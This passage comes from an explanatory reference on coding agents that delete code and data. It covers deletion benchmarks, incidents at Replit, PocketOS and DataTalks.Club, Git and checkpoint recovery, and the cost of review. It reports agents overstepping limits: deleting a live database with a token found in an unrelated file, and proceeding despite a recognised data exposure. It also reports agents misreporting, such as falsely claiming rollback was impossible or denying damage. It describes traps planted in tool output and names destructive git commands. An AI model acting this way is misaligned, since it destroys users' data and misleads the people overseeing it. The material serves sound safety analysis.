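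Neither study includes the total number of sessions, which is needed to calculate a rate. As a hypothetical example, 134 destructive operations would be about one for every 75,000 sessions if there were ten million sessions, or one for every 7.5 million if there were a billion. The true rate would also depend on how many users lost files without opening an issue.

An error rate per deleted line is even harder to estimate. Agents may correctly remove many thousands of lines for every line they remove wrongly, but people don't file issues about successful cleanups. A team therefore can't use the two studies to work out how likely a particular 5,000-line deletion is to be wrong.

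The numbers also can't be added together, because both studies include GitHub issues about Claude Code from overlapping periods and probably count some of the same events. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the monthly number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July. Agents could have become more dangerous, or more people could have been using them.

### Deleting the wrong file in a controlled test

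A *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks, avoids this problem because researchers know how many times they ran each agent. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of ordinary programming tasks. It contains about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories. Some ask the agent to write a function, some to run or test one, and others to manage files.

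In each file-management task, the agent has to delete a particular file, find and delete a file that doesn't belong, move a function to a new file, or move a function to an existing file. The researchers took the file that doesn't belong from another repository and put it in a folder where its references to other code no longer worked. An agent can identify it by reading the files and checking their references.

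After each run, the researchers compared the files in the repository with the original set. If any file was missing and the task didn't require deleting it, they recorded an unrequested deletion. The table shows the results for file management. The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent failed to complete the task.

| Harness | Model | Unrequested file deletion | Task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
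| smolagents | GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 40.5% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 12.0% | 72.0% |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.0% |

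The deletion figures are more reliable than the task-failure figures because they come from a direct comparison of files. The researchers used a language model to judge whether a task had failed, and in a check on 200 runs it agreed with human annotators only 72% of the time.

GPT-5 made unrequested deletions twice as often in smolagents as in Agno, so the harness matters. Agno's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it safer, because with GPT-5 it failed 72% of the tasks, and an agent that gets little done has fewer opportunities to delete the wrong file. Claude Code almost always completed the task but still deleted something it shouldn't have in about one run in eight.

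Agents seldom deleted files during unrelated work. The rate of unrequested deletions was 0.5% or less for every combination when the task was to write a function, and reached 3.5% when the task was to run or test code. Do and colleagues found that agents looking for the file that didn't belong often didn't check its references and removed the wrong one, which probably explains a good part of the higher figures. This also suggests that asking an agent to clean up is riskier than asking it to add something, even if it behaves well in other work.

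These percentages cover only the removal of whole files. In the file-management tasks, GPT-5 in OpenHands also changed a function that it was only supposed to move in 38% of runs, and Claude Code did so in 30%. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since the count includes changes to the descriptive text inside a function as well as to its working code. But a reviewer can miss an altered function in a large restructuring, where the old version appears as a deletion in one place and the new version as an addition somewhere else.

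Do and colleagues gave agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash extra rules, such as inspecting the relevant files first, but this did little to prevent unrequested deletions. Across all tasks, the rate of these deletions fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents. The researchers then built CODE-KIT, a system that gives the agent only the rules and specialised tools that suit the current task. With it, the rate was 4.4% in OpenHands and 2.5% in smolagents. The improvement was limited partly because OpenHands agents could still use the general file editor and the shell.

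All the agents in this test used models from 2025, so the percentages are out of date for current systems. The tasks are also short and artificial, and two of the four kinds of file-management task consist of deleting something, so a rate of 12% here does not mean that 12% of ordinary sessions end with a missing file.

### Tests that contain traps

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 212 programming tasks. In some, the user asks for something harmful. In others, a file, a search result or the output of a command contains a harmful instruction or misleading information. The tasks cover nine kinds of harm, including destructive operations such as deleting or overwriting the user's existing work, dropping a database table and rewriting a shared Git history. Cleaning up temporary files that the agent created doesn't count as destructive.

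An agent may avoid harm only because it isn't capable enough to reach the trap, so the researchers made a harmless twin of every task, with similar work but no trap. They ran the agent four times on each version. A task is included in the safety score only if the agent completed the harmless twin all four times, and it counts as unsafe if the agent caused harm in at least one of the four runs with the trap. Programs checked the files, logs and databases for harm, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account or another model's judgment.

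Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caused harm on 20.9% of the tasks that counted. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the July 2026 deletions, caused harm on 63.6%. The two Codex models completed the harmless versions of the tasks equally often, so an agent's competence at programming is not a good guide to whether it will avoid damage.

These rates cover all nine kinds of harm together, not deletion alone. Every task also contains a trap, while most real work doesn't. Destructive operations and running untrusted code were among the areas where stronger models had improved most over weaker ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that deleting existing resources involves a clear decision about what might be lost. Models did much worse at spotting unsafe third-party packages, whose use can look like an ordinary engineering choice.

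The repeated runs show whether the failures are random. Across all the harnesses in which the researchers tested it, Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19.1% of single runs. If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure in four runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.191)⁴ ≈ 57%.

The actual figure was 25.4%. Most combinations of task and harness never led to harm, but 103 of the 769 led to harm all four times. The model therefore seems to fail consistently in certain situations. If a team has run an agent safely on one type of deletion a hundred times, it has learned less than it might think about how safely the agent will handle a different type.

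Ten of the eleven models did worse when the trap was in the surrounding material than when it was in the user's request. The exception was Opus 4.8, which did slightly better when the trap was in the surrounding material. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done much worse in that case.

Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code without permission checks and Codex without approvals or its built-in sandbox, both on isolated test machines. This setup resembles the full-access mode in which, according to OpenAI, most of the July deletions happened. Users who keep the permission prompts and sandbox on will probably see less harm than these results suggest. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which the researchers think could raise or lower the measured harm.

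For some models, the rate of harm depended heavily on the harness. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in Codex. Codex's standing instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent has no such guidance. In one Codex run, another model, Kimi-K3, recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions ruled out asking for confirmation and went ahead. This fits OpenAI's warning that telling GPT-5.6 to be persistent made destructive workarounds more likely. The instruction to persist may explain GLM-5.3's result, but the harnesses also differ in other ways, including their reasoning settings, and most models showed a much smaller difference between the two.

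Even an agent that recognises a danger can misjudge how to contain it. In one task, an agent had to rename some data files and found a suspicious program meant to do this. It copied the files to a temporary folder, which it called a sandbox, and ran the program there. But the program could still write outside that folder, and it left ten junk files in the real project. The agent then rejected the program and renamed the files correctly by itself. If the program had deleted the project's files, the agent's test would have destroyed the project.

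## Why is deleted code easier to supervise than deleted data?

Agents delete data for much the same reasons as they delete code: they pick the wrong target, or they take a cleanup further than anyone asked. But a person can catch or repair the mistake more easily when it is in code under version control. The full text of the change is visible, the change doesn't take effect immediately, a programmer can try it in isolation, and the team can undo it from a stored copy. The databases that agents destroyed at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lacked most of these protections.

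### Four properties of a code change

In the voucher example, the diff showed the reviewer all 200 lines that would disappear. The equivalent database command is much less informative:

```
DROP TABLE vouchers;
```

A command that deletes a table's data looks the same whether the table has ten records or ten million. A reviewer has to query the database separately to find out, and nobody can read ten million records. A code diff has limits too, since it shows which lines a change removes but not what depends on them.

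A person can spend a day reviewing a deletion on an unmerged branch, but a database normally carries out a command as soon as it arrives. A program can group commands into a *transaction*, which the database discards unless the program commits it, but an agent can commit its own transaction a moment later without waiting for a review.

Programmers can also run the changed code in a test environment before merging it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction file disagreed with the existing code. Codex rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Nobody depended on the rewritten code, so the failures did no harm. A similar trial of a database deletion requires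 a copy of the database, which takes storage space and may put customers' data on another machine.

A programmer can restore a committed file from Git without relying on the agent's account of what it deleted, and can revert one commit while leaving later ones in place.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an action is reversible only if the software running the agent holds a recent snapshot and can restore the earlier state without outside help. Under this test, a deletion that only a cloud provider's staff can repair is irreversible, even if they succeed.

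A change is *visible* if a person can inspect its full effect, ideally beforehand. It is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state with a small, known amount of effort. The table compares a pull request with the three database losses.

| Deletion | Content shown | Delay | Trial in isolation | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a pull request | Yes, in the diff | Until the merge | Yes, on a branch | Yes, in earlier commits |
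| Replit, July 2025 | No sign of it | None | No | Yes, but the agent denied it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No, only a disk's identifier | None by the route the agent used | No | Three months old; only the provider could reach a newer one |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Available in a plan that nobody checked | None, because approval was automatic | No | Only the provider could reach it |

### Replit: the agent said rollback was impossible

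On Replit, people build and host applications by giving instructions to an agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building. Fortune reported that month that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The application was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

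The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, describes a stored history of data changes that typically goes back up to seven days. The rollback presumably used this history. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have let the history expire.

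Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole session, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The Stack questioned whether a project built so quickly deserved to be called "production".

A later experiment suggests that agents more often give no account of the damage than a false one. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents damaged a database in 739 trials, and at least 149 of these (about 20%) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of the 149, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its turn limit. In at least 26 other trials, the report missed or denied the change. A programmer can run `git diff` to see what changed whatever the agent reports, but a database owner needs an earlier copy for comparison.

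Masad announced three changes: separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, where it can try changes. By default, users can restore the live database to any second in the past seven days, which only helps if they notice the loss in time. They can also shorten this window to six hours or turn it off.

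### PocketOS: one request with no delay

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that the agent searched for an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on an account. It found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a *volume*, a virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

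PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes, so it could be used to destroy a database. Crane says that every Railway token had such broad permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replied on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

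The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so a person reading it could not have told that the volume held customer records. The request also went through Railway's API, which deleted volumes at once, whereas the company kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it in the dashboard. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee gave the same explanation to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April.

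The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Earlier articles that treat the missing three months of data as permanently lost, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, are therefore out of date on that point. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who have not set up their own, which probably explains the recovery. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

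Abdelwahab also says that Railway now holds deletions made through the API for 48 hours, but a later support reply contradicts him. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), a user reports deleting a live project on 18 June with Railway's command-line tool. Railway replied that deletions through that tool or the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The change may not have covered every route, or the reply may have relied on old information. A customer could settle the question by deleting an unneeded volume and trying to restore it.

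A delay on deleting volumes wouldn't prevent every loss. The user docrocket-mad reported deleting a whole group of tables with a command inside the database, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command left the volume in place, so there was no volume deletion to cancel, and the user had to ask Railway to look for a disaster backup.

### DataTalks.Club: a plan that nobody read

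Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Terraform keeps a *state file*, its record of the resources it manages. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), Grigorev explains how this file led the agent to destroy the live course platform:

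1. He had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
4. The agent ran `terraform destroy`, which destroys everything in the state file.

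Grigorev saw the agent's proposal to use `terraform destroy` and did not object. It argued that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them with Terraform would be cleaner. This was sensible as long as the state file listed only the duplicates. Terraform can show what it is about to destroy, as in this shortened, made-up plan:

```
# aws_db_instance.courses will be destroyed
# aws_vpc.main will be destroyed
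Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy.
```

Grigorev would have seen from the first line that a database was on the list, but automatic approval kept Terraform from pausing for him to read it. PocketOS's provider had no such pause to skip on the route the agent used.

The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Grigorev upgraded his support plan to get faster help, which added about 10% to his cloud costs, and while he waited he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. AWS support found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

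Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. An untested backup might be incomplete or unreadable, so the daily test makes the time and effort needed for a restore much more predictable. He has also turned on deletion protection, and he reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.

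### The disputed AWS outage

An AWS outage in December 2025 is harder to assess because Amazon disputes the published account. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that one of AWS's systems was interrupted for 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

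Amazon replied that user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, caused the outage, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder quotes Amazon as calling AI tools' involvement a coincidence.

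The two explanations are compatible, since an agent may choose a destructive action that an overly broad role permits. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which adds a reviewer and a delay. Neither side reports any lost data. A company can rebuild an environment from its configuration, but its users go without the service until it does.

### How Meta adds a trial period

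Meta deletes data at a far larger scale than any of these companies, and its procedure includes several of the missing stages. Meta described the procedure in a 2023 engineering post. A system called SCARF, which also removes dead code, looks for whole types of data that have fallen out of use, such as a table left over from a discontinued app. It then works through these steps:

1. SCARF searches Meta's code for references to the data and measures how often running programs read it. It ignores reads by backup systems.
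2. If it finds no use, it files a ticket to warn the team responsible. The team can object, but SCARF doesn't wait for approval.
3. After a set time, it blocks all reads and writes, so any program that tries to use the data gets an error.
4. If no problem emerges during a further monitoring period, it deletes the data and records the action.
5. Many of the data systems keep backups for a while afterwards.

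During the block, programs behave as if the data were gone, but it still exists. Engineers can presumably end the trial by lifting the block. This resembles testing a code deletion on a branch, except that the trial happens on the live system and a mistake can cause an outage. If Railway had blocked PocketOS's volume before deleting it, the rental companies would still have lost access to their bookings, but only until someone lifted the block.

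The trial catches only programs that run during the block, so it could miss a script that runs once a year. The code search helps because SCARF won't automatically delete data that any searchable code refers to, even a debugging script nobody uses. Engineers can override this if they know the reference is obsolete.

In the year before the post, SCARF removed petabytes of data from 12.8 million data types in 21 storage systems. Meta gives no error rate, though it says engineers only rarely find that SCARF has overlooked a use. No person needs to approve each deletion, but people have two chances to object and a period in which a mistake is easy to fix.

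### When is a review worth its cost?

Whether a person should check a particular deletion depends on how likely it is to be wrong and what a mistake would cost. The following rule is this reference's own illustration, not a published formula. A review pays for itself when

r < p(1 − m)[(1 − q)c + ht + qL].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Cost of the review | to be compared |
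| p | Chance that the deletion is wrong | 0.05 |
| m | Chance that the review misses the mistake | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that nobody can restore what was lost | 0.01 or 0.4 |
| c | Cost of restoring it | $200 |
| ht | Harm per hour (h) times the hours until someone notices (t) | $2,000 |
| L | Value of what is lost if nobody can restore it | $50,000 |

The expression in square brackets is the average loss from a wrong deletion. The part before it, p(1 − m), is the chance that a review prevents a mistake, or 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 with these values.

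Suppose an agent deletes committed code and q is 0.01. A wrong deletion then costs $198 + $2,000 + $500 = $2,698 on average, and the review is worth about $94. If q is 0.4, the average cost rises to $22,120 and the review is worth about $774. At $100 an hour, $94 would pay for just under an hour of a reviewer's time, and $774 would pay for more than seven hours.

The higher value of q, 0.4, matches the share of reports in which Zhong and colleagues found that work was permanently lost. Those reports concern files, not databases, so 0.4 is not an estimate for a typical database. It only illustrates how much the answer depends on whether a restore will work.

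Reviewing code deletions is still useful when the code can be restored. With q at 0.01, about $70 of the $94 comes from the harm done before anyone notices. If the accounts department discovers the missing voucher module only after months of wrong figures, and the harm reaches $20,000, the review would have been worth about $724, even though one Git command can restore the file.

The reviewer may also be less likely to spot a mistake when the agent is deleting data. A person who sees only a request to delete volume `3d2c42fb` has little basis for judging it, and needs to see what the volume contains. With q at 0.4, raising m from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the value of the review to about $111, although a mistake costs as much as before.

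A working backup can be worth more than the review. Without review, each deletion has an expected cost of p times the bracket, or about $1,106 when q is 0.4 and $135 when q is 0.01. A backup that lowers q from 0.4 to 0.01 therefore saves about $971 per deletion, compared with $774 for the review. The rule leaves out some costs, such as review delays and correct deletions that a reviewer wrongly blocks.

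### Is the difference only a matter of infrastructure?

One objection is that deleted code is easier to supervise because of infrastructure such as Git, not because of the nature of code or data. A programmer who overwrites the only copy of a source file loses it just as surely as someone who drops a table loses its data. A database with snapshots, delayed deletion and test copies would have much the same protection as a Git repository.

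Recent systems support this objection. Neon can create a *branch* of a database, a separate copy that takes little time or storage to make because it shares all unchanged data with the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover an agent's local files and remote data together. If an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, a rollback has to undo both, or the database will refer to a file that no longer exists.

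Software can also show the effect of a data deletion before it happens. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests CAPER, a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, but the command also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and CAPER blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. But this database was a tiny file, and copying a large live one before each command would be much harder.

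*BranchBench* (2026) found that agents' workloads push existing branching databases to their limits, even when a single agent is working on one task with no other users. Better engineering may well solve this.

A harder problem is that live data keeps changing. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer table at 10:00 and someone notices at 14:00, after the shop has taken 300 orders. Restoring the whole database to 09:59 brings back the customers but removes the orders. The shop can instead restore the old version separately and copy the missing table across, but it must then reconcile the old records with later changes. Replit warns in its documentation that a restore replaces the live data and that users can't afterwards restore to a later point. Code changes too, but more slowly, and Git can usually reverse a single deletion without discarding later work.

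A snapshot also cannot undo what has already happened outside the system. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents, distinguishes restoring an agent's own state from taking back what is already visible to the outside world. Restoring a perfect copy of PocketOS's database that afternoon could not have helped a customer who had reached the rental counter in the morning. Deployed code can also have effects that restoring it won't undo, but a pull request normally gives the team a chance to catch the mistake before deployment.

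Recovery tools may also miss changes because of how the agent made them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an undo log that saves a file before the harness edits or deletes it, but the log misses changes made by shell commands. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. Recovery failed in 45 cases and was only partial in 54. One user found that reverting an agent's work undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Like other collections of public complaints, this one may overstate how often the tools fail.

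The objection is right about much of the difference, so the label "code" or "data" is a poor guide to how much supervision a deletion needs. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) instead rate each action on a five-level scale of how reversible it is. They rated 536 agent tools and built a guard that holds risky actions for approval. The guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 recorded runs that contained an identifiable attack, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing stopped it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval. However, when a reviewer working with an AI assistant rated 148 of the tools, only 75 ratings matched the originals, so people may often disagree about whether an action can be undone.

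## When can deleted code not be recovered?

Agents delete files that Git never recorded, and sometimes they delete Git's records. According to Git's handbook, work lost before a commit is probably gone for good, but people can almost always recover work they have committed. Programmers can often restore a file from Git years after an agent deleted it. Even when a team gets its code back, it may not be able to undo the damage done while the code was missing.

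### What Git keeps, and for how long

If an agent deletes a file and commits the deletion, the previous commit still contains the file. Each commit points to the one before it, and a branch is a name for the latest commit in the chain. Git keeps every commit it can reach from a branch, with no time limit. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives the example of a 5 MB file that someone commits by mistake and removes in the next commit. Everyone who copies the repository afterwards still downloads the file.

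Commits can also drop out of a branch. For example, `git reset --hard` can move a branch back to an older commit, so that the branch no longer leads to the newer ones. Git has a second record for such cases, the *reflog*, which lists the commits that a branch, or the user's current position (`HEAD`), has pointed to. In this made-up session, an agent has reset a branch and dropped the commit `e94b2d5`:

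```
$ git reflog
7c1e0aa HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to 7c1e0aa
e94b2d5 HEAD@{1}: commit: Add refund rules
$ git branch rescued e94b2d5
```

The first command finds the lost commit, and the second creates a branch that points to it, which makes the code available again.

By default, Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days, or 30 days if the branch no longer leads to the commit, as after a reset. Once no branch, tag or reflog entry leads to a commit, Git's routine cleanup (*garbage collection*) can remove it permanently. An older edition of Git's manual lists a two-week grace period for unreferenced objects, but a commit is normally older than that by the time its reflog entry expires. The automatic cleanup does nothing until a repository has around 7,000 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles (Git's compressed archives), so a lost commit in a small project may survive much longer than 30 days,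 though this isn't guaranteed.

An agent can also delete Git's recovery data before these periods end. `git reflog expire --expire=all --all` removes reflog entries of any age, and `git prune --expire now` removes unreferenced objects immediately. Git's handbook uses similar steps to remove an oversized file, so an agent asked to shrink a repository would have a legitimate reason to run them. If only the reflog is gone, `git fsck --full` can still find unreferenced commits until they are pruned.

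Other copies of the repository protect against this. A *clone* includes the project's entire history, so every colleague who has one has a backup of the commits they have downloaded, and the server has another. But these copies don't include commits that nobody pushed, and the reflog covers only the local repository. An agent with permission to push may also be able to damage the server's copy with a *force push*, which replaces the server's version of a branch unless the server's rules forbid it.

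### Work that Git never recorded

In the thread *Antigravity deleted 1900 lines of code before committed to git* on Google's developer forum, a user wrote of the deletion that "it should not even be possible". The user gave few other details, and didn't include the command or the request that led to it. Git does not prevent such a loss. An agent can write 1,900 lines in an afternoon, so a user who commits once a day can lose far more code between commits than someone who types it all by hand.

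Some of Git's own commands discard uncommitted work. Wizard Zines, which publishes illustrated programming guides, lists three dangerous ones:

- `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes to tracked files.
- `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track.
- `git checkout`, followed by a branch and a file name, replaces the file with that branch's version.

An agent might undo a failed attempt by running a command that discards uncommitted changes. If the user had edited the same file an hour earlier and not committed the changes, they would be lost along with the agent's.

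Code added with `git add` but never committed is a partial exception. Programmers run this command to prepare a file for a commit, and it copies the file's contents into Git's storage. After a hard reset, `git fsck` may still find those contents, though without the file name, until Git's cleanup removes them.

A project can also have Git ignore certain files by listing them in `.gitignore`. Zhong and colleagues point out that these files are often sensitive or large. A typical example is `.env`, which holds passwords and settings that a team deliberately keeps off the server. Git's list of changed files normally leaves out ignored files, so a reviewer who reads the whole diff won't see that one has disappeared. `git clean` skips ignored files by default but deletes them too if the agent adds `-x`.

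Git records nothing outside the repository either. After the December 2025 command deleted three project folders and a home directory, Git might have been able to restore the project folders, but not the user's documents or other programs' settings. Zhong and colleagues explain that tracking every file an agent can reach would take a lot of computation and storage, because Git has to scan folders to detect changes and store separate copies of the changed files.

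An agent can also delete or overwrite the `.git` folder, which holds the project's version history. If only that folder is lost, the current code survives but all the earlier versions are gone. A command that deletes the whole project folder usually removes both the code and its history, which can then be recovered only from a copy stored elsewhere.

### What checkpoints record

Many coding agents have their own undo feature, which saves copies of files, usually called *checkpoints*, during a session. The table compares five agents, using documentation from Claude Code, Kiro (*Checkpoints and rewind*), Tabnine, GitHub and Cline (*Checkpoints*). The row for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, describes the feature as of June 2026, but GitHub has since changed it.

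| Agent | When it saves a snapshot | Can undo shell commands | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each prompt | No | Most edits by sub-agents; linked files |
| Kiro | When a built-in tool changes a file | No | Changes made through external tools |
| Tabnine CLI | When a built-in tool changes a file | No | Everything done in YOLO mode |
| Copilot CLI | At each prompt | Yes | Files over 10 MB; steps that change more than 500 files |
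| Cline | After each edit or command | Yes | Files outside the project |

The most serious gap for deletions is that some tools' checkpoints don't cover shell commands. Claude Code can undo an edit that empties a file, but if the agent removes the same file with `rm`, rewinding won't bring it back. Tabnine creates its checkpoints during the pause for approval, so a user who turns off the prompts also loses the checkpoints, just when they would be most useful. Copilot CLI covered shell commands, but its limit of 500 files excluded the largest deletions.

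Restoring a checkpoint can also delete code. According to GitHub, a rewind in the June 2026 version of Copilot CLI also reverted the user's own edits, removed every file created since the snapshot, and could not be undone. Kiro users can also lose edits they made by hand after a snapshot. Someone who has just lost files should copy whatever is left before using the undo command.

Checkpoints are also usually stored on the same machine as the code. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the feature is off by default and saves snapshots to a hidden Git repository in the user's home directory. A command that wiped the home directory, like the one Shumer reported, would also delete these snapshots. Cursor stores its checkpoints locally and cleans them up automatically. Claude Code keeps the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes the session's snapshots about 30 days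 after saving the last one. Both vendors tell users to keep using version control.

Cline comes closest to a complete record of a project, because it saves a checkpoint of all the project's files after each command, including files that Git doesn't track. Its makers claim that this makes mistakes almost harmless, which is reasonable for files inside the project. But they also suggest that people with very large repositories consider turning checkpoints off, because checkpoints can use a lot of storage and slow the agent down.

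Few checkpoints cover anything beyond files. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint in the VS Code editor doesn't reverse deployments, network requests or changes to external services. Replit's checkpoints are an exception because they include connected databases, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

### Code that comes back too late

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, about one in ten users noticed the harm only later. By then, restoring the old code may not be enough. Suppose an agent removes the web shop's `vouchers.py` in October, and in November a colleague renames a function that the voucher code used. If someone restores the original file in January, it will fail as soon as it calls the function by its old name. The colleague would have noticed the problem in November if the file had still been there.

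Git's command for undoing a commit, `git revert`, stops if later commits have changed the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the restored code depends on something that has changed elsewhere. The project's tests might catch the problem if someone restores the voucher tests too.

Finding the deletion also takes time. `git log -- vouchers.py` lists the commits that changed the file, even if it no longer exists. If an agent removed only a few lines from a file, a programmer can search the history for commits that added or removed specific text, but only if somebody remembers what the missing lines contained.

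A missing security check can do harm that no restoration undoes. In this made-up example, a shop lets customers download their invoices:

```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice):
    if invoice.owner != user:
        raise PermissionError
    return invoice.pdf
```

An agent trying to fix a failing download might delete the second and third lines. The download then works, but every other customer can also open that invoice. Restoring the two lines takes seconds, but the shop still has to find out from its access logs, if it kept them, who opened which invoices while the lines were missing, and then tell the people affected. It also has to change any passwords the documents contained because, as Zhong and colleagues put it, a leaked credential "cannot be unread".

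### Deleting a database by deleting seven lines

The gap between restoring code and restoring what it controls is widest in infrastructure code. Suppose the shop describes its live database in a Terraform file, shortened here:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier          = "orders-live"
  engine              = "postgres"
  instance_class      = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage   = 100
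  skip_final_snapshot = true
}
```

1. A programmer asks an agent to remove unused configuration. No other file in the repository mentions this block, so the agent deletes it.
2. The pull request shows seven removed lines. The tests pass because they use a separate test database, and a colleague merges the change.
3. The deployment system runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`. Terraform's state file lists a database that the configuration no longer contains, so Terraform destroys it. Because of the `skip_final_snapshot` setting, AWS doesn't save a last copy.
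4. Customers' orders start to fail. The programmer reverts the commit, and all seven lines return.
5. The next `terraform apply` creates a new database with the same name, type and size. It contains no orders.

Git restored all of the code, but not the shop's orders, which were never stored in it. To recover them, the shop needs a backup that survived the deletion. In the DataTalks.Club case, the automated snapshots visible to the owner disappeared with the database. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it refuse to destroy a resource, but the setting goes inside the resource's block, so an agent that deletes the block also removes the protection.

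If the block had described a server that stored no data, reverting the commit would have been enough to rebuild it. Users would still have been without the service in the meantime, as in the disputed AWS outage.

A deletion is reversible only if a copy of the code exists somewhere the agent cannot change, such as on a server that rejects force pushes from the agent's account. Someone also has to notice the deletion before the copy expires or the missing code causes harm that restoring it cannot repair.

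## Can a human reviewer judge a very large deletion?

A reviewer can rarely judge a very large deletion by reading it. At one second a line, 38,000 removed lines would take more than ten hours, and the lines don't show what else depended on them. Checking narrower things is more useful, such as which surviving files the agent edited and why it classified the deleted code as unused. Reviewers may not have time even for that, because agents can increase the number of pull requests much faster than a company adds reviewers.

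### What the diff leaves out

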